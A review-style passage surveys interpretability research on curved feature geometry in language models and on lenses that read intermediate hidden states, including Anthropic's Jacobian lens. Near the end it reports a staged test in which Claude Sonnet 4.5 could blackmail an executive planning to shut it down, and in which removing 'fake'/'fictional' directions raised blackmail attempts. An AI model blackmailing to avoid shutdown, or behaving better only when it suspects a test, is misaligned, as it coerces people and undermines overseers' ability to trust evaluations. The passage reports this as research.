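Bhalla and colleagues argue that this tiling explains several of the earlier results. A curve can be tiled equally well in many ways, so different runs would find different units. Pushing one local unit moves the hidden state off the curve, so steering would be weak. A label for one piece can't describe the whole curve. They don't test these explanations against the earlier results.

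Gerasimov and colleagues partly tested the first. The directions of unstable units occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the main dimensions from one run described the unstable units of other runs almost as well as that run's own. In an artificial example with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a shared plane, autoencoders found the ordinary features in nearly every run, but units for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs can therefore divide the same region in different ways.

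This supports the idea of interchangeable units more than the idea of curves. The regions in the artificial example are flat, and the unstable units in GPT-2 spread over about 60 percent of the available dimensions, which is a lot for a few simple curves. The unstable units' labels mostly mention parts of words, capital letters and punctuation, and seldom anything that varies smoothly, like temperature.

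The explanation for weak steering faces a more serious objection. ReFT-r1 also steers with a single direction per concept, but it scored 0.543 in AxBench, while autoencoder units scored 0.165. Any harm from leaving a curve should affect both methods, so most of the gap must have another cause, such as poor labels or poorly chosen directions. Tiling also doesn't explain why units from random networks get such good label scores.

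A direct test would steer with a whole group of tiling units and compare the results with steering with single units on the same concepts. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along curves, and its answers changed smoothly. But they located those curves with labelled examples, such as the days of the week, not with the autoencoder's units.

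## When do a feature's values form a curve or a surface?

Some features take many values in a natural order, such as the day of the week, a person's age or the number of characters in a line. For several of these features, researchers have found that the values lie in order along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. They call such a curve or surface a manifold. A model could instead store such a feature along one direction, with a larger amount for a later value, or give each value its own direction.

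### Weekdays and months in circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such features with sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The sparsity penalty encourages tiling, so an autoencoder should use many units with similar directions to represent a feature that fills a plane. The researchers grouped units by cosine similarity, reconstructed hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the results. Weekdays and months each appeared in order around a circle in both models, as did the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

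They count a feature as truly two-dimensional if no rotation splits it into two independent coordinates, or into two parts that are never active together. A circle qualifies because its coordinates constrain each other; for example, if one is 1, the other must be 0. Real data meet this definition only roughly, so they scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 units on how closely each one met it. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. It is unclear why the search found so few other interpretable shapes.

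To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. Mistral answered 31 weekday questions and 125 month questions correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the task.

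For the intervention, they took the hidden state at the word "Monday" and fitted a linear map from its five main dimensions to a circle. They then moved the state to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole hidden state from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the state to points inside or outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The plane that the autoencoder had found worked nearly as well as the fitted one, even though it had not been fitted to these questions. Because the intervention averages out everything else, it shows that the circle is enough to determine the day, but not that the model normally relies on the circle alone.

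### Character counts along a twisting curve

To predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the width of earlier lines, and the length of the next word, though its input is only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose that the researchers wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

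They averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve similar to a helix. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.985. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that the values lie on a straight line, because a curve can rise steadily in one direction while it turns in others, as a spiral staircase does.

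Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the loss where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. In another test, the researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average hidden state for that count with the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps nearby counts further apart than a straight line of limited length, on which the counts would be so close together that noise would blur them. It also needs far fewer dimensions than giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, which would take 150.

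The curve also helps with the calculation. Attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve against the other. In a simplified version with circles, a count c sits at angle cθ and a width w at angle wθ. If a head rotates the count by a further nθ, the inner product of the two points is

cos((w − c − n)θ)

which is largest when exactly n characters remain. Several heads with different values of n together give a precise estimate. The model then holds the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

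### How word statistics produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circles from how often words occur near each other. Their proof concerns word embeddings, the older models with one fixed vector per word. Training makes the inner product of two word vectors approximate

M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

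where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. M_ij is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict.

The main assumption is a symmetry in which M_ij for two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are, counted the shorter way round the week. In an invented example, M_ij is C(0) = 1 for a day with itself, C(1) = 0.6 for neighbours, C(2) = 0.3 for days two apart and C(3) = 0.1 for days three apart, with the days numbered j = 0 to 6.

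Now take a wave that gives day j the value cos(2πkj/7), where k is the number of full cycles per week. Multiplying M by this wave replaces each day's value with a weighted sum of all seven values. The days m places before and after day j have the same weight, and their values add up to

cos(2πk(j + m)/7) + cos(2πk(j − m)/7) = 2 cos(2πkm/7) cos(2πkj/7)

The result is therefore the same wave, multiplied by

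λ_k = C(0) + 2 C(1) cos(2πk/7) + 2 C(2) cos(4πk/7) + 2 C(3) cos(6πk/7)

A vector that a matrix only rescales is an eigenvector, and the factor that rescales it, here λ_k, is its eigenvalue. The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, with a size proportional to √λ_k.

| Cycles per week, k | Eigenvalue λ_k | Radius √(2λ_k/7) | Share of variance among the days |
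|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 12% |

For k = 1, the cosine and sine together give day j the position

0.64 × (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

These are seven evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. The constant wave, k = 0, gives every day the same coordinate, so it only shifts the circle. A plot of the two main dimensions shows this circle because the first pair has the largest eigenvalue. If any two different days were equally likely to occur together, all three pairs would have the same eigenvalue and no circle would stand out.

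Sequences with two ends, such as historical years, produce similar waves, but the curve stays open. The faster waves appear as ripples in the curve, and they may also explain the twists in the character-count curve. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that leads to the circle of fifths.

Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on Wikipedia and found that the co-occurrence of months depends mostly on the interval between them. Word embeddings trained on the same text show the predicted circle. For language models, the evidence is only observational. Hidden states of months and years in Gemma 2 2B form similar shapes, but no theorem proves that a transformer's must. Even for word embeddings, the proof has gaps. Its simplest version excludes negative eigenvalues, but real co-occurrence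 matrices have many, and the theory usually gets the absolute size of the waves wrong. When words and their neighbours have separate tables, one table can be transformed by an invertible matrix and the other adjusted to compensate, as at the output layer, so the training objective alone doesn't determine whether the shape is a circle or an ellipse.

When Karkada and colleagues set all co-occurrences between months to the chance level, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The order came from how often each month appears near other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but number words were not. A circle can therefore come from co-occurrence frequencies alone, which would explain why GPT-2 has one that it can't use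 for calendar questions.

### Estimates on a curved surface

Word frequencies in the training text can't directly explain a curve for something the model has to infer from the prompt. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the bell curve defined by a mean and a standard deviation. The model has one token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token distribution gives the probability it assigns to each of these numbers. After about 100 numbers, this distribution closely matched the one the numbers were drawn from.

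The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The hidden states formed a smooth curve in each case, and the two curves were roughly perpendicular. The hidden states for both quantities together form a more complicated surface. Adding a step along one curve to a step along the other didn't correctly predict the hidden states for other combinations of mean and standard deviation, so the two don't contribute independently.

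Linear probes still distinguished the nine means with 87 percent accuracy in the first layer and 99 percent in the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve. When the source's mean switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's mean followed quickly. The model's spread widened at first and took about 300 numbers to return to normal.

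In the steering test, Sarfati and colleagues tried to shift the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. They took the difference between the average final-layer hidden states for means of 700 and 300, and added half of it to the states for 300. As the mean approached 500, the distribution became much wider. When they instead moved the states along a smooth curve through the averages for the intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

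The output layer doesn't make this side effect inevitable. Halfway between two final hidden states, every logit is the average of its two values, apart from the rescaling by the normalisation. Suppose the two states give exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100. The log-probability of the number 500 is 2 below the peak in both, so its average is also 2 below. The number 300 is at the peak of one and 8 below the peak of the other, so its average is 4 below. A normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation has the same gap of 2 between these numbers, so straight-line steering would have worked perfectly for such distributions.

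If the model's log-probabilities instead stopped falling at 6 below the peak, the gap would shrink to 1, and the steered distribution would be too wide. The widening therefore probably comes from the log-probabilities the model assigns to very unlikely numbers. The normalisation would, if anything, narrow the distribution.

### Steering around the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight steering in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the hidden states in layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output distributions. These also form a loop, because the model gives some probability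 to the days next to the right answer.

They did the same for months, letters and ages. Distances along the two curves matched closely in all four tasks, but straight-line distances between hidden states matched less well. To steer from one value to another, they replaced the hidden state with 50 successive points, either along the curve or along a straight line. The last two columns of the table give the total departure from the curve of ordinary outputs; lower is better.

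| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Same, straight line | Departure when steering along the curve | Same, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday changed the most likely answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving along a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any single day.

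Part of this result follows from the design. The curve passes through the average hidden states for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model naturally answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" there. The measure of success also favours paths through neighbouring values, but someone who wants to change Monday to Thursday may not care which values come in between.

The reverse test is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the curve of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it. Many hidden states can give the same few probabilities, so the search didn't have to return to the original curve. For weekdays, the states it found had an R² of 0.77 with the curve through the averages and 0.42 with a straight line. For ages, the fit was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

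They also tested a surface that the model had to learn from the prompt. They assigned arbitrary words to the places on a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a random walk between neighbouring places. The hidden states formed a curved sheet, and they could steer the model up and down the sheet with little change in horizontal position. In all these tasks, they knew the order of the values in advance and the model's answer was one of those values. They haven't tested the method on features like refusal or flattery, which affect whole answers.

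### Is the week a ring or seven points?

The weekday curve is interpolated between seven measured points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether the interpolated parts represent anything in the model. They built the curve for Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, but steered at the word for the day in layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train."

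Equal steps around the ring now had very unequal effects. The output and the later hidden states hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. The researchers also measured how strongly small changes in layer 2 affected layer 28, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies suggest that ordinary hidden states lie in such insensitive regions, so the states between the spokes seem unlike those that normally occur in the model. Steering in layer 28 gave smooth changes, as in the earlier study, which suggests that the smoothness comes from steering so close to the output.

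A point between Monday and Tuesday does not seem to stand for late Monday. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the hidden state towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw this too, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the hidden state the same distance along a direction outside the ring's plane, derived from early and late times, changed the prediction by between one and two hours.

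As sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became less certain about the day, the hidden states moved towards the centre of the ring along one day's spoke. They did not move to the points between days, which could have represented this uncertainty. In ordinary web text, the words before a weekday shifted the states for all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this common shift, the states formed seven separate clusters.

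These results are strong evidence against reading the weekday ring as a continuous scale. They may not apply to colours, temperatures or character counts, which have many more values. The sensitivity pattern is weaker evidence than the tests with hours and uncertain dates, since part of it came from the logits of the weekday names.

### Does a curve refute the idea of feature directions?

The linear representation hypothesis claims that each feature lies along a single direction and that features add up. A feature whose values form a circle contradicts only the first claim. The circle lies in a plane, and the hidden state can still be the sum of a point on the circle and the contributions of other features.

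Linear probes can also read positions on a circle. Two probes give the coordinates, and a probe that points at Wednesday's position reads highest on Wednesday. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, and they added a footnote saying so after an early version of their paper set off a debate about the word "linear".

A circle can be described as two ordinary directions whose amounts are linked, but steering every day of the week forward by one takes a rotation, which no single added vector can provide. If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and Tuesday is about 51 degrees further round at (0.62, 0.78), the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same step to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday. The step that moves Monday forward to Tuesday therefore moves Thursday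 back towards Wednesday.

A defender of the view that features are directions can reply that seven values need only seven directions, and that a suitable difference vector exists for each pair of days. The spokes that Gupta and colleagues found fit this view well. For weekdays, then, the choice between a circle and seven overlapping directions may be mostly a matter of convenience, although a list of directions leaves out the calendar order. The case for a curve is stronger for character counts, because six dimensions hold 150 values and attention heads use the curve's shape to compare lengths. The claim that every feature has one direction is probably false, but all of these results are consistent with the weaker claim that features add up and lie in low-dimensional subspaces.

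### Shapes that only look important

A projection can also show a shape that the model's computation doesn't use. Seven points in a space of thousands of dimensions normally span six dimensions, and a linear map with a shift can send them to any seven points in a plane. For example, it could place the weekdays on a perfect circle in alphabetical order. A fitted projection therefore needs a test on new data or a limit on the dimensions it can use. Plots of the main directions of variation are more trustworthy because they aren't fitted to a shape chosen in advance, but researchers still choose which pair of dimensions to show.

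In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) address this by fitting several rival shapes, including lines, circles and clusters, and scoring them on held-out examples. In three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, dates fitted a circle best when the question was who did something first, and clusters best when it was who was born in a certain season. Adding noise to the fitted subspace made the models' answers worse, while adding the same amount to random subspaces had almost no effect. This shows that the subspace matters, but not which shape the values form in it, because noise would do the same harm if they lay on a line. The scores of rival shapes were also often close.

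A model may not calculate by rotating around a circle, even when its values form one that affects the answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B computes "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Its months lie in a circle, but it does not rotate August by half a turn. For the addition it uses waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal numbers, rather than the calendar's period of 12. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because moving a point on the month circle can change which month the model starts from when it adds.

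A cleaner shape doesn't guarantee better performance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that training a model to place its character counts on an ideal helix raised the fit to the helix from an R² of 0.69 to 0.93, with an average error of 7.3 characters in placing line breaks. Training towards an evenly spaced straight line gave a larger error, 8.4 characters. Ordinary training on the line-breaking task reduced the error to 4.6 characters, although the fit to the helix barely changed, at 0.73.

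## What do the middle layers hold before the next word is chosen?

The output layer takes only the last hidden state as input, so much of what a model computes never appears directly in the next-token distribution. Probes and fitted curves can recover some of it, but a researcher first has to decide what to look for. A lens avoids this by turning an intermediate hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the researcher can read as a ranked list.

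### Three lenses

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a general formula for lenses of this kind:

q = softmax(W norm(M h_ℓ + b))

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W is its unembedding matrix. The three best-known lenses differ only in the matrix M and the vector b.

| Lens | M | b | Assumption |
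|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No change to h_ℓ | Zero | Every layer uses the output layer's coordinates |
| Tuned lens | Learned | Learned | A good guess at the final prediction reveals what the state holds |
| Jacobian lens | Average effect of small changes | Zero | One linear map can stand in for the later layers in every text |

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output layer to a middle layer's state. It fails when the middle layer stores the right information in different coordinates. Suppose the state in a middle layer of the weather model is (1, −2), and the remaining layers only rotate it a quarter turn to (2, 1). The logit lens gives "windy" the highest score, 0.5, although "grey" will have the highest score after the last layer.

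The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects for such changes. For each layer, researchers train M and b so that q comes close to the model's final distribution p. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

averaged over many texts. The model's own predictions serve as the targets, so nobody has to label anything.

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate M from the network itself. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in a final hidden state changes when one number in the earlier state changes slightly. The lens uses the average

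J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text with 128 tokens each. In the rotation example, J_ℓ is the quarter turn itself, so the lens correctly favours "grey".

Including later positions in the Jacobian lens is important. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan. At "Jordan", a model recalls basketball, although "basketball" is seldom the next word. Strengthening the part of the hidden state that represents basketball makes the word more likely later in the text, so the lens can detect it. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the lens that used only the current position did little better than the logit lens.

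### Why a trained lens skips ahead

A lens trained to predict the model's output, such as the tuned lens, can show an answer before the model has computed it. To answer one question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments below 58 percent.

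A simplified case shows why the two lenses differ. Let x be the amount of "spider" in a hidden state, and suppose it is 0 in half of all texts and 1 in the other half. Later layers add one unit of "eight" if x is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The best straight line through these cases has a slope of 1, so a fitted lens shows "eight" whenever "spider" is present. But a tiny change to x from 0 or 1 doesn't change the amount of "eight", so the average rate of change is zero and the Jacobian lens shows only "spider".

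This advantage depends on how the hidden states are distributed. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a known theorem to show that the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit if the hidden states are normally distributed. If x were normally distributed with the same mean and spread, both slopes in the example would be 0.80, and the Jacobian lens would skip ahead too. Yan and colleagues treat the departure from a normal distribution as a source of error, but it may be why the lens works for someone who wants to see intermediate steps.

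If later layers respond to a feature only once it passes a threshold, the average Jacobian can be near zero even though the feature has a large effect.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two did on all six. But it was the worst of the three at predicting Claude's next token, and the tuned lens was the best. The right lens therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to predict what the model will write or find the intermediate concepts it is using.

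### From noise to concepts to the next word

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. Readable concepts appear at about 38 percent of the depth. From about 92 percent, the readings turn into the word the model is about to write.

In the middle layers, the lens often shows words that are neither in the prompt nor next in the output. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list about 71 percent of the way through the layers. 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, came first only in the final layers. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then the rest of "crookedly" in the last few.

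Post-training changes some of these readings. In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still processing that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". At the same point in the pretrained model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels".

These boundaries could come from the lens rather than the model, so the researchers also ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They replaced a country's token vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, (1 − α) e_B + α e_A, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as α rose. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This supports a real change at that depth,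 though the earlier layers may still hold something that could be put into words.

### A small part of the hidden state

Each row of W J_ℓ, called a lens vector, is a direction associated with one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so enough lens vectors combined could reproduce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore approximate each state as a sum of only a few lens vectors with positive weights, and stop adding vectors when another would improve the approximation no more than a random direction would.

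In the middle layers, the typical list has about 25 vectors. They explain at most 10 percent of the variance of the hidden states beyond what the same number of random directions would. The researchers call the set of all short sums of such vectors the J-space. Most of the hidden state lies outside it, including much of the information about syntax. Even so, the next MLP's output in these layers was up to about ten times as large for a lens vector as for a random vector of the same length.

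Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After reading only "shark" in a list of animals, Claude had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" among its top readings. With lists of related words, nearly all 80 words of the family appeared after the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read. With unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer.

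Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. However, they take no position on whether Claude has experiences, which is still debated.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether Claude uses these directions, the researchers exchanged the amounts of two lens vectors in a hidden state and left everything else unchanged. If a state contains 3 units of "soccer" and none of "rugby", it afterwards contains none of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby". For vectors that overlap, the calculation is

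h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where the columns of V are the two lens vectors, c holds their amounts in h, and σ swaps the two amounts.

Researchers asked Claude to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. When they replaced "soccer" with "rugby" inside the model, Claude named rugby. Across the categories, the new item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

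The researchers then built a vector for each concept without the lens. They took the hidden state just before Claude answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a sum of 16 lens vectors and a remainder, and scaled all changes to the same size.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
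| Lens vectors | 88% |
| The concept vector's part inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The part inside the J-space held only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance. When the researchers kept the lens amounts at their original values, the remainder's small effect fell from 5 percent to zero, so that effect also passed through the J-space.

This result is partly expected, because the researchers chose the lens vectors for their effect on what the model writes. A better test uses a concept that the model needs for its answer but doesn't write. For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires Claude to identify a spider. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unwritten step, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet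 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. If the vector for "ant" just contained some "6", both swaps should work at the same depth. Nanda considers the result good evidence against that simpler explanation, although in his own tests on an open model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

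The split between the J-space and the remainder was also less clear here. On 90 questions, swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer to the intended one in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. Holding the lens amounts fixed reduced the second figure to 6 percent. The remainder can therefore affect the answer, but seems to do so mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

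One vector can serve several tasks. Exchanging the "France" vector for the "China" vector changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such tasks with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that had only a weak reading before the swap.

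### What works without the J-space

Other swaps affected some tasks but not others. Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read the question. When asked which language the passage was in, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

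Line breaks gave a similar result. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line as a position on a twisting curve, and Sonnet 4.5 can also wrap lines at the right width. No numbers appeared in the lens readings while Sonnet 4.5 wrapped lines, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can evidently use a count even when the lens can't read it.

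In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten tokens Claude was most likely to write next. Removing vectors over the widest range of layers cut accuracy on questions with a hidden step to nearly zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less, and Claude did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, grammar judgements and finding answers in a passage.

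Performance dropped sharply on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, where the altered Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than the unaltered Haiku 4.5. On mathematics problems, performance held up better when Claude wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, which fits the idea that written steps can replace hidden ones.

The researchers call the unaffected tasks "automatic" and the others "flexible", but say they can't predict which group a new task will belong to. The removal may also harm long answers for a simpler reason. It leaves the likely next tokens in place at each position but can delete words the model would need a little later, which matters more in a sonnet than in a multiple-choice test.

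Another weakness of ablation is that cutting a channel harms performance whether it carries a finished answer or only a fact that another component still has to use (He and Wu, 2026, *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*). He and Wu built a small model in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. In the original text, Jeff is in the room with the football, and Bill is at the hospital. In a second text, Bill is in the kitchen with the football.

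The researchers copied the first module's message from the second text into the run on the original text and asked where the football was. If the message contained the finished answer, the model would answer "kitchen". If it contained only the name Bill, the other module would look him up and the model would answer "hospital". In 97 percent of cases, the model gave the kind of answer expected if the message held only the name. This test could show whether Claude's J-space takes part in a calculation or only passes results along, but He and Wu ran it mainly on their own model with 6.9 million parameters. The swaps in Claude are closer to this test than the ablations are, because swapping in "ant" led to the number of an ant's legs without any message copied from a text about ants.

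### What the Jacobian lens can miss

The lens has one direction per token, so it can identify only concepts whose names are single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. The list also doesn't show how its entries relate. It might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing what has eight legs.

The vocabulary affects what researchers find. In the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and two junior researchers found tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" in the readings for ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. An English vocabulary would probably have no single token for such a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues suggest ways to derive vectors for longer phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also addresses this problem.

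Averaging causes further errors. Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B that the error of the linear map grows with distance from the output, which could explain the noise in early layers. They also found a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. When they averaged over only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest effects, the lens became considerably better at finding intermediate concepts. The early layers of Claude may therefore hold concepts that the standard lens can't read.

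### Replications and practical tests

Nanda and his colleagues reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 passages instead of 1,000. Anthropic's tests had shown that ten passages were enough to beat the other two lenses. The method therefore needs little compute, and Nanda's team got reasonable results on a model with 397 billion parameters after about an hour on eight processors.

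*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Both lenses also shared a bias that correlated with token frequency (0.656), but removing it didn't change which lens did better. A low score at predicting the next token would be consistent with the results on Claude, where the Jacobian lens also came last. GPT-2 may also be too small to do much multi-step reasoning.

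*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that run the same layers several times. Concepts that a question should have brought into the readings ranked no higher than matched control concepts, whether or not the question was asked. In Claude, by contrast, "adjective" appeared in the readings when the question was about parts of speech, but not when it asked only for the next word. A model's ability to bring a concept into the readings on request may therefore depend on its architecture or size.

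Anthropic also used the lens to look for concerns that Claude doesn't write down. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Early in the prompt, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for these words, along with related directions, reduced the share of answers that called the situation a test from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda thinks part of the effect may be trivial, because removing the directions makes the model less likely to write words like "fake", and a model that hasn't written that a scenario is fake may then behave differently.

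He recommends using the lens to suggest explanations, which researchers should then check by other means. A reader of his review tested whether the lens could detect answers in which the model had followed a hint without mentioning it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

### Three phases between candidates and a choice

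In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni used tuned lenses to follow the next token itself. They trained the lenses on 226 million tokens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They write each lens's matrix as M = I + A, where I leaves the state unchanged and A is the correction. The directions A responds to most strongly show where the lens finds information about the next token.

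The researchers compared these directions between neighbouring layers. Similarity rose over the first layers, stayed high through a long middle stretch, and fell towards the end. They divided the network into three phases, with one boundary in each half.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the layers | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Trained lens ranks the final choice first | 20% to 35% of positions | Rises to about 56% | Rises further |
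| Logit lens ranks it first | About 1% | 3% to 10% | 30% to 50% |

(The paper puts the first figure for the trained lens at about 20 percent in one place and 28 to 33 percent in another.)

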